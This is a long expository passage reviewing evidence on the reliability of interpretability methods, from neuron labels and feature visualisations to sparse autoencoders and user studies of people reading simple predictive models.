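In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a label that missed the other two patterns.

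Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing how the lists were chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists of sentences that activated a neuron most, compared with 14 per cent of the lists of random sentences. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Both annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the lists for random directions, which are sums of all the neurons with random weights. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the neuron to represent the concept the sentences share.

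Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by noting that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. Some meanings carry over between datasets. In the novels, 27 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 6 per cent showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

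### Artificial images

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested feature visualisations on the last layer of a standard image classifier, where each unit stands for a known class. If the artificial image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The researchers scored this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The artificial images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only after that.

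The image for the cat unit may still look like a cat, so the label "cat" can be right. But the network computes the unit's high activation differently for this image than for real photographs, so the image's details are a poor guide to how the network recognises cats in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that one can infer very little about a feature's activations on other images from the images that activate it most and least. For example, suppose one feature's activation equals the share $x$ of an image that is striped, and another's equals $x^{10}$. Both are lowest at $x = 0$ and highest at $x = 1$, so they can have identical visualisations. For an image that is 80 per cent striped, the first activation is 0.80 and the second is 0.11. They show that unless one already knows a lot about the function, one can't even reliably tell from visualisations whether a new image's activation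 is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations show unrelated patterns while it classifies ordinary photographs almost as before. The team recommends using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it.

### Descriptions written by a language model

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, a score that only the top 0.6 per cent reached.

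Even these had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Randomly paired labels and neurons scored zero on the combined measure, so the descriptions contained some information. But errors compound in a formula with several terms. If a text fits five labels that each have a precision of 0.64, and the errors are independent, all five features will be active only about 11 per cent of the time.

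A description with such a high score could be wrong so often because the score used just ten text samples, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong for half of the cases it covers. If 0.1 per cent of texts contain "2001", the chance that one of the five random samples does is about 0.5 per cent, so the error will almost never affect the score. Among the 300 neurons, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall.

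Huang and colleagues then tested whether replacing neurons' activations changed the model's answers. The model can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If some neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. No single neuron had such an effect on any task they tried, so they replaced the activations of whole groups with similar labels. Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as random groups of the same size, except for neurons labelled as responding to numbers. Groups chosen by how well their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so the model has groups of neurons that can change its answers.

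The wording of a label can also make it hard to test. For example, it's unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", which often leaves their scope unclear.

### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for these failures is that neurons are the wrong thing to label. A network may represent many more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept spread over many neurons and each neuron involved in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the network's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

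$$x \approx z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_md_m$$

The directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the same for every input. The new features are $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and most are zero for any one input. Training adjusts both the directions and the rule for computing the features, so that the sum stays close to $x$ while few features are active. Some versions apply the lasso penalty to the $z_j$, and others limit how many can be active.

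A sparse final layer has few nonzero weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features but use only a few dozen or a few hundred at a time. The features it learns can also be arbitrary, as the lasso's choice among correlated features can be. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) cites a finding that autoencoders trained on identical data from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features.

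### When too few features are active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a sparser dictionary can have less clean features, contrary to a common assumption. They generated artificial activations from five true features at right angles to one another. Each was active 40 per cent of the time, so on average two were active at once. One, $f_0$, tended to be active together with each of the others.

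An autoencoder that used two features per input on average learned all five features, $f_0$ to $f_4$, correctly. A second autoencoder started from that correct solution but could use only 1.8 features per input on average. Training moved it away from the solution, and the learned features that had matched $f_1$ to $f_4$ each took on a part of $f_0$. When $f_0$ instead tended to be active without the others, those learned features each took on a negative part of it. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative Harry Potter component.

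An autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing correlated concepts in one feature. Suppose 80 per cent of texts about hockey also mention Canada, both concepts have strength 1, and the autoencoder may use only one feature per text. If it uses the pure hockey direction, it misses Canada in 80 per cent of these texts, for an average squared error of 0.8. If it uses hockey plus 0.8 of Canada, the error is 0.2² = 0.04 when the text mentions Canada and 0.8² = 0.64 when it doesn't, or 0.16 on average. The mixed feature reconstructs the texts much better, but it may also respond to texts about Canada that have nothing to do with hockey. The texts that activate it most would probably still be about hockey, so it would probably be labelled a hockey feature.

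The same thing happened in a larger example with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. When only five features were allowed to be active, the trained dictionary had an average squared reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Mixing affected all the features in that case. Allowing 18 active features also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most sparse autoencoders in common use have too few active features.

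### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether good scores on the standard tests show that a dictionary has found the network's real features. They began with artificial data whose true features were known. Each input combined about 20 of 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features.

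When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. So it was possible to recover the features, but not to tell from the variance explained which design had done so. The test was simpler than a real network because the true features were independent of one another.

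The team then trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with three partly random baselines. The first kept its directions fixed at random values, and the second kept them close to their random starting points. The third computed its features with fixed random weights, so the inputs that activated each feature were largely random.

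They scored the labels by having a language model write a description of each feature and then use it to tell texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't. The nearly random directions scored about 0.87 and the fully trained dictionary 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50. With random activation patterns, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. Here are the results on three other tests for one of the designs:

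| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation patterns | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a single feature can identify a concept such as a text's topic or sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary this large, some features will match any given concept by chance. Causal editing replaces some features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

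According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained dictionaries, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines. The baseline that did best on probing scored only 0.55 on editing, where an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.50 because half of the score is for leaving other facts alone. Across several models and layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

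Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $r$, which allows more learning than "close to random" may sound. For a true feature $f$ at right angles to $r$, the direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ meets this limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with $f$. A purely random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. The team's calculation that such a dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given true feature applies only to an exact match. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

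These results still mean that an accurate label doesn't show that the network uses the feature. A dictionary whose directions are at least partly random can have labels that predict its activations almost as well as a trained dictionary's labels do. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights often got similar label scores to those trained on real models. This is possible because a feature can respond to a word in the input even if the model has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

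### Are the tests themselves any good?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard tests, partly on artificial data with known features. Sparse probing did reasonably well, in that dictionaries closer to the true one generally scored higher, with correlations from about 0.5 to 0.9 for concepts the dictionary could capture. But the test was too easy to distinguish between good dictionaries. In one version, nearly all of them were over 99 per cent accurate, although their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

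Two other tests failed badly. One ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones, and scores on both could fall during training. Chanin could not check label scores or causal editing this way, because both need real language and the artificial features have no meaning to describe. So nobody knows how closely a label score of 0.90 corresponds to finding the right features.

Two intervention studies can report different effects for the same feature just because they switched it off at different words. To measure what a feature does, researchers commonly switch it off at the word where it is most active and record how much the model's predictions change. Noël trained six dictionaries from the same starting point, varying one setting at a time, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. In any two dictionaries, only 13.9 per cent of features were most active at the same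 word, compared with 3.5 per cent by chance. When each feature was switched off at its own most active word, 7.6 per cent of the variance in measured effects appeared to come from differences between dictionaries in what particular features did. That share fell to about zero when all six dictionaries were measured at the same words.

### Sparse formulas over dictionary features

If dictionary features correspond to real concepts, a short formula built from them should predict well, especially when data are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to those features. They compared this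 approach with five ordinary methods that used the language model's activations directly.

They asked whether a practitioner who already had the ordinary methods would gain from adding the dictionary. For each task, the practitioner would pick whichever method did best on validation data. A dictionary formula was picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the dictionary slightly lowered average performance on new data. The dictionary didn't help on average when there were few examples or when one answer was rare, and the formulas did worse than plain logistic regression when some training answers were wrong. This is probably because a dictionary reproduces the activations imperfectly and so loses information that the ordinary methods can use.

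The formulas also did worse when the test data differed from the training data, and a feature's label can hide this weakness. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one feature was labelled "mentions of living rooms". It ranked positive cases above negative ones 99 per cent of the time on English sentences but only 64 per cent of the time on French translations, because it responded to the English phrase. The label was accurate for the English texts, but a reader could not tell from it that the feature detected the wording rather than the meaning.

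Some labels were wrong. A feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified places in Italy almost perfectly. A reader of a sparse formula for that task would see a large weight on scientists' names and might invent a reason for it.

### Finding faults and forming hypotheses

Labels can be useful even when the formula isn't the most accurate. In a task to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that performed well but responded mainly to full stops. They checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. A classifier trained on these data could score well without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

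Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and its results often differed from the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of the sentences where they differed really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from the dataset, the vote differed from the dataset's label on 25 per cent of them. The feature was more accurate than logistic regression on those sentences, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have been worse on the rest.

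The team later found both faults using ordinary logistic regression as well, by looking at the texts it scored highest. The dictionary's main advantage was convenience, since its features already had labels on a public website and it split the evidence into parts that a person could examine one at a time. In both cases, the researchers treated the label as a hypothesis and checked it against the data, much as Wong and colleagues did with Debiased-BERT.

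Researchers have also begun to use labelled features to suggest hypotheses. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) predicts from a clinical trial's written plan whether the trial will finish or stop early. A language model named 11,082 dictionary features, and a second model tried to identify new passages that activated each feature, given only its name. Of these names, 1,772 (16 per cent) passed. A lasso-type regression then used 162 of these features to predict completion. Working through 162 features by hand would be difficult, but each has a tested name and a link to the passage that activated it.

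Under the strict test, features from a random dictionary and ordinary neurons got usable names roughly half as often as trained features did. This suggests that the choice of dictionary matters more than the average label scores above imply, though many features from a random dictionary still got names that passed.

Adding up the weights gave the right answer 65.2 per cent of the time, averaged over the two outcomes, compared with 61.0 per cent for a language model that read the plan. When the language model was also given the feature names and each feature's association with the outcome, it reached 71.2 per cent. Giving it only the names didn't help. When Shen reversed the direction of every association, the language model's accuracy was 18.2 points lower than with no help, so it was relying on the associations even when they were wrong.

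For this evidence, Shen compares the early-stopping rate among trials that have a feature to the overall rate, and does not use the feature's coefficient. This avoids the reversed signs that correlated features can cause, but it doesn't make the association causal. One feature associated with stopping early is a requirement for laboratory confirmation of cancer. The requirement might make it harder to recruit patients, or it might only mark a trial as a cancer trial, and cancer trials may stop early for other reasons. To find out, a researcher could start by comparing cancer trials with and without the requirement.

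## Do people who can follow a small model notice when it is wrong?

Most experiments on readers test whether they can work out what a formula will predict. A few also test the separate skill of knowing when to distrust the prediction, by giving people a case or a dataset in which something is wrong and counting how many notice.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

In the largest of these studies, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Some had a model with two features and others had one with eight. Some saw the coefficients, while the rest saw only the predictions. The two-feature model was

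$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

All participants saw the same apartments and all eight measurements of each. With one exception, the two models' rounded predictions were also the same, so differences between the groups came from how the team presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even the people who saw no coefficients.

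People who could simulate the model didn't use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying it.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000, or about \$1.5 million, because it adds \$350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by \$541,000, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the prediction, but the estimates of those who could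 see the coefficients were further from the real price. People with no model did best on that apartment.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they learned there was a model. This time, seeing the coefficients made no detectable difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes.

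The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and tested 800 people with or without a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than those who could not, as before. With the warning, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the displayed numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. But two coefficients and a constant aren't a lot to take in. A visible sum may also make a price look justified. A warning would help in either case, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

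The study also gives a good reason for making coefficients visible. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could read the \$350,000 coefficient in the formula. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule in a similar way. A readable formula helps people look for faults in a model, which is a different task from using the model to price a series of apartments.

The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Collinearity produces this kind of reversed sign. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that it may have confused people or looked like an error. The experiments measured only price estimates and confidence, so they don't show how anyone interpreted the negative weight.

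### Faults planted in the data

Perhaps people with more training would do better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset based on the 1994 US census, along with a model that predicted whether each person earned more than \$50,000. Six of them had a generalised additive model with a graph for each feature. The other five had a model made of many decision trees, with plots of SHAP values. The team had built four faults into the data and asked about each affected feature:

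| Fault | What the team did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | cut weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | gave federal employees three different names | 1 of 11 |

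On average, the data scientists noticed one of the four faults, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They did better on two more general questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, didn't know why, and decided it made sense.

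The redundant education columns are the closest test here of the problem of overlapping features. Three of the 11 data scientists noticed the redundancy, which is a poor result, but with so few people the true rate among similar data scientists could be anywhere from about 6 to 61 per cent.

The team then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half of them saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds of people rated the model favourably for deployment.

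Only 1.9 per cent of participants accurately described what the score on a single-feature graph represented, and 48 per cent didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers.

Compared with people using SHAP, people using the additive model read its plots more accurately and with less effort, and they were more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled. More experienced people gave lower deployment ratings. Readable models and training both seem to help, but neither came close to making the faults obvious.

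### Biased weights on a university

To notice a proxy, people have to know what it stands for. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw a logistic regression's prediction for each applicant, and some also saw a chart of how much each displayed feature contributed to it. The team had altered real loan records so that the model would be biased against women. One version of the model used gender, and the other used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

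In the first ten cases each person saw, the model predicted repayment for 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. The chart made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but made no significant difference to how fair they thought it was when it used university. The chart also led people to accept fewer women in both versions, so even those who could see the bias tended to go along with it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions instead of challenging them.

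After the first ten cases, the team told people the model was biased. It also told some of them which universities were linked to women, and gave others only a general warning about proxies. Among people judging the university version, those who had the chart became more aware of the unfairness and accepted more women. Without the chart, learning about the bias and the women's colleges changed people's opinion of the model but not their decisions. The weights therefore helped once people had information the formula didn't contain.

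A college's name is a readable feature, so this is direct evidence that people can miss a proxy even when they can read the inputs and see the weights. However, the evidence comes from one artificial bias, and local people might recognise a postcode more easily as a proxy for race.

### Should Tom buy an office plant?

People can also draw causal conclusions from a description of a model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend called Tom on how to raise his salary. An AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. One group also read that the system would have predicted a higher salary if, for example, Tom had owned an office plant. The experiment covered nine features, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment.

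In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read these statements were more willing than those who saw only the prediction to recommend that Tom acquire the features in order to earn more. But they didn't rate the features as better predictors of salary, which suggests that the statements changed their beliefs about causes in particular. A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect. In that experiment, a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, not causes, reduced the recommendations to about the level of people who had seen no such statements.

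The participants never saw a coefficient, but a coefficient supports the same kind of statement. If a salary formula has a positive weight on office plants, Tom's predicted salary would be higher if he had a plant. The note's effect is some reason to doubt Wasserman's view that people will read coefficients causally however often we warn them. But the participants answered right after reading the note, and they already had good intuitions about haircuts and salaries. A warning may do less for a doctor who uses a formula every day, or for anyone reading about an unfamiliar feature.

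### A score that ignores what the features mean

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) wrote separate questions to measure the simulatability and decomposability of formulas. The formulas were random combinations of up to four unnamed variables. They collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, recruited mostly through university departments and online posts.

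In one simulatability question, people were given values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and had to pick which of four numbers was closest to the output. In others, they had to match a formula to its graph. In the decomposability questions, they had to say how the output behaves as one variable moves through a range, for example whether it stays bounded or is always defined.

The team did not report the two skills separately. It pooled the answers, multiplied the share of correct ones by people's confidence, and fitted a linear model to the result:

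$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{f} - 4.5\,n_{c}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols in the formula, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and $n_c$ the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. A plus sign lowers the score by 0.7 points and a sine lowers it by 4.1, plus another 4.5 if the sine is taken of a square root. The score accounts for about half of the variation in the results, so length alone poorly predicts how hard people find a formula.

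We can also use it to compare two formulas from earlier sections. The prostate formula, with its three clinical measures, has 13 symbols and six operations, so it scores 79.1 − 2.6 − 3.0 = 73.5. The invented fraud formula, with the anonymous components V14, V4 and V10, has the same counts and the same score. But only the prostate formula is decomposable in Lipton's sense. The survey's version of decomposability tests whether someone can follow the mathematics one variable at a time, so it is closer to a second test of simulation.

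### What simulation tests leave out

Recent studies still rely heavily on simulation. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan and Wang, 2026) models how people reason when they try to predict an AI's decisions on tabular data. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) adds a task in which people look for an input change that would alter the model's output. It notes that earlier studies disagree about whether linear weights or rules help people more. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people read contributions off a model's graphs and predicted how changing a feature would change the output.

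These tasks all test how well people can read the model, so someone can get full marks without knowing what the features mean or whether the formula describes the world correctly. The annotators who guessed a sparse decision layer's choices from pictures of its features faced opaque inputs, but they too were predicting the model's output.

*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the features themselves. The researchers asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers' health. For each dataset, they trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on five that were both informative and well understood. For the health data, the second model used age and weight in place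 of two blood measurements and was practically as accurate as the first.

When people saw written explanations from both models side by side, they said they understood the version with familiar features better in 185 of 300 choices for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. When other people rated the explanations one at a time, the difference wasn't significant. Both measures record how well people feel they understand, and the confidence of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study is a reason not to rely on that feeling. Rossberg and colleagues suggest measuring actual comprehension next.

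### An experiment on opaque and correlated features

A direct test would keep the formula fixed and change only what people know about its features. Researchers could generate the data by computer, so that they know every relationship and every causal effect. One group would see the features' true names, a second would see codes such as V14, and a third would see plausible but false names. Everyone would get the same cases and the same short formula, such as the one from the section on reversed signs:

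$$\hat y = -0.22\,x_1 + 0.78\,x_2$$

The questions would cover all three readings. The first would ask what the formula predicts when both features equal 1. The answer is 0.56, whatever the features are called. The second would ask whether people with a high $x_1$ tend to have higher or lower outcomes. They tend to have higher ones, because the features have a correlation of 0.8. The formula doesn't show that correlation, so half of each group should see it, and for the others the right answer is "can't tell". The third would ask whether raising $x_1$ would lower the outcome, which nobody can tell from the formula and the correlation alone.

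A test should include both sound formulas and formulas with a planted fault, such as two swapped columns. If 60 per cent of readers object to the faulty formulas and 55 per cent object to the sound ones, readers are suspicious of the formulas in general and barely able to tell which are faulty. About 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fall in correct answers from 50 to 30 per cent. Doctors or lenders should take part as well as online volunteers, because they know which coefficients in their own field should be positive or negative.

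If sparsity is enough for interpretability, the three groups should do about equally well on every question. If the features' meaning matters as much as the earlier sections suggest, the groups will do equally well only on the arithmetic questions. The group with false names may do worst, because people who see a name like V14 can tell that they don't know what it means.
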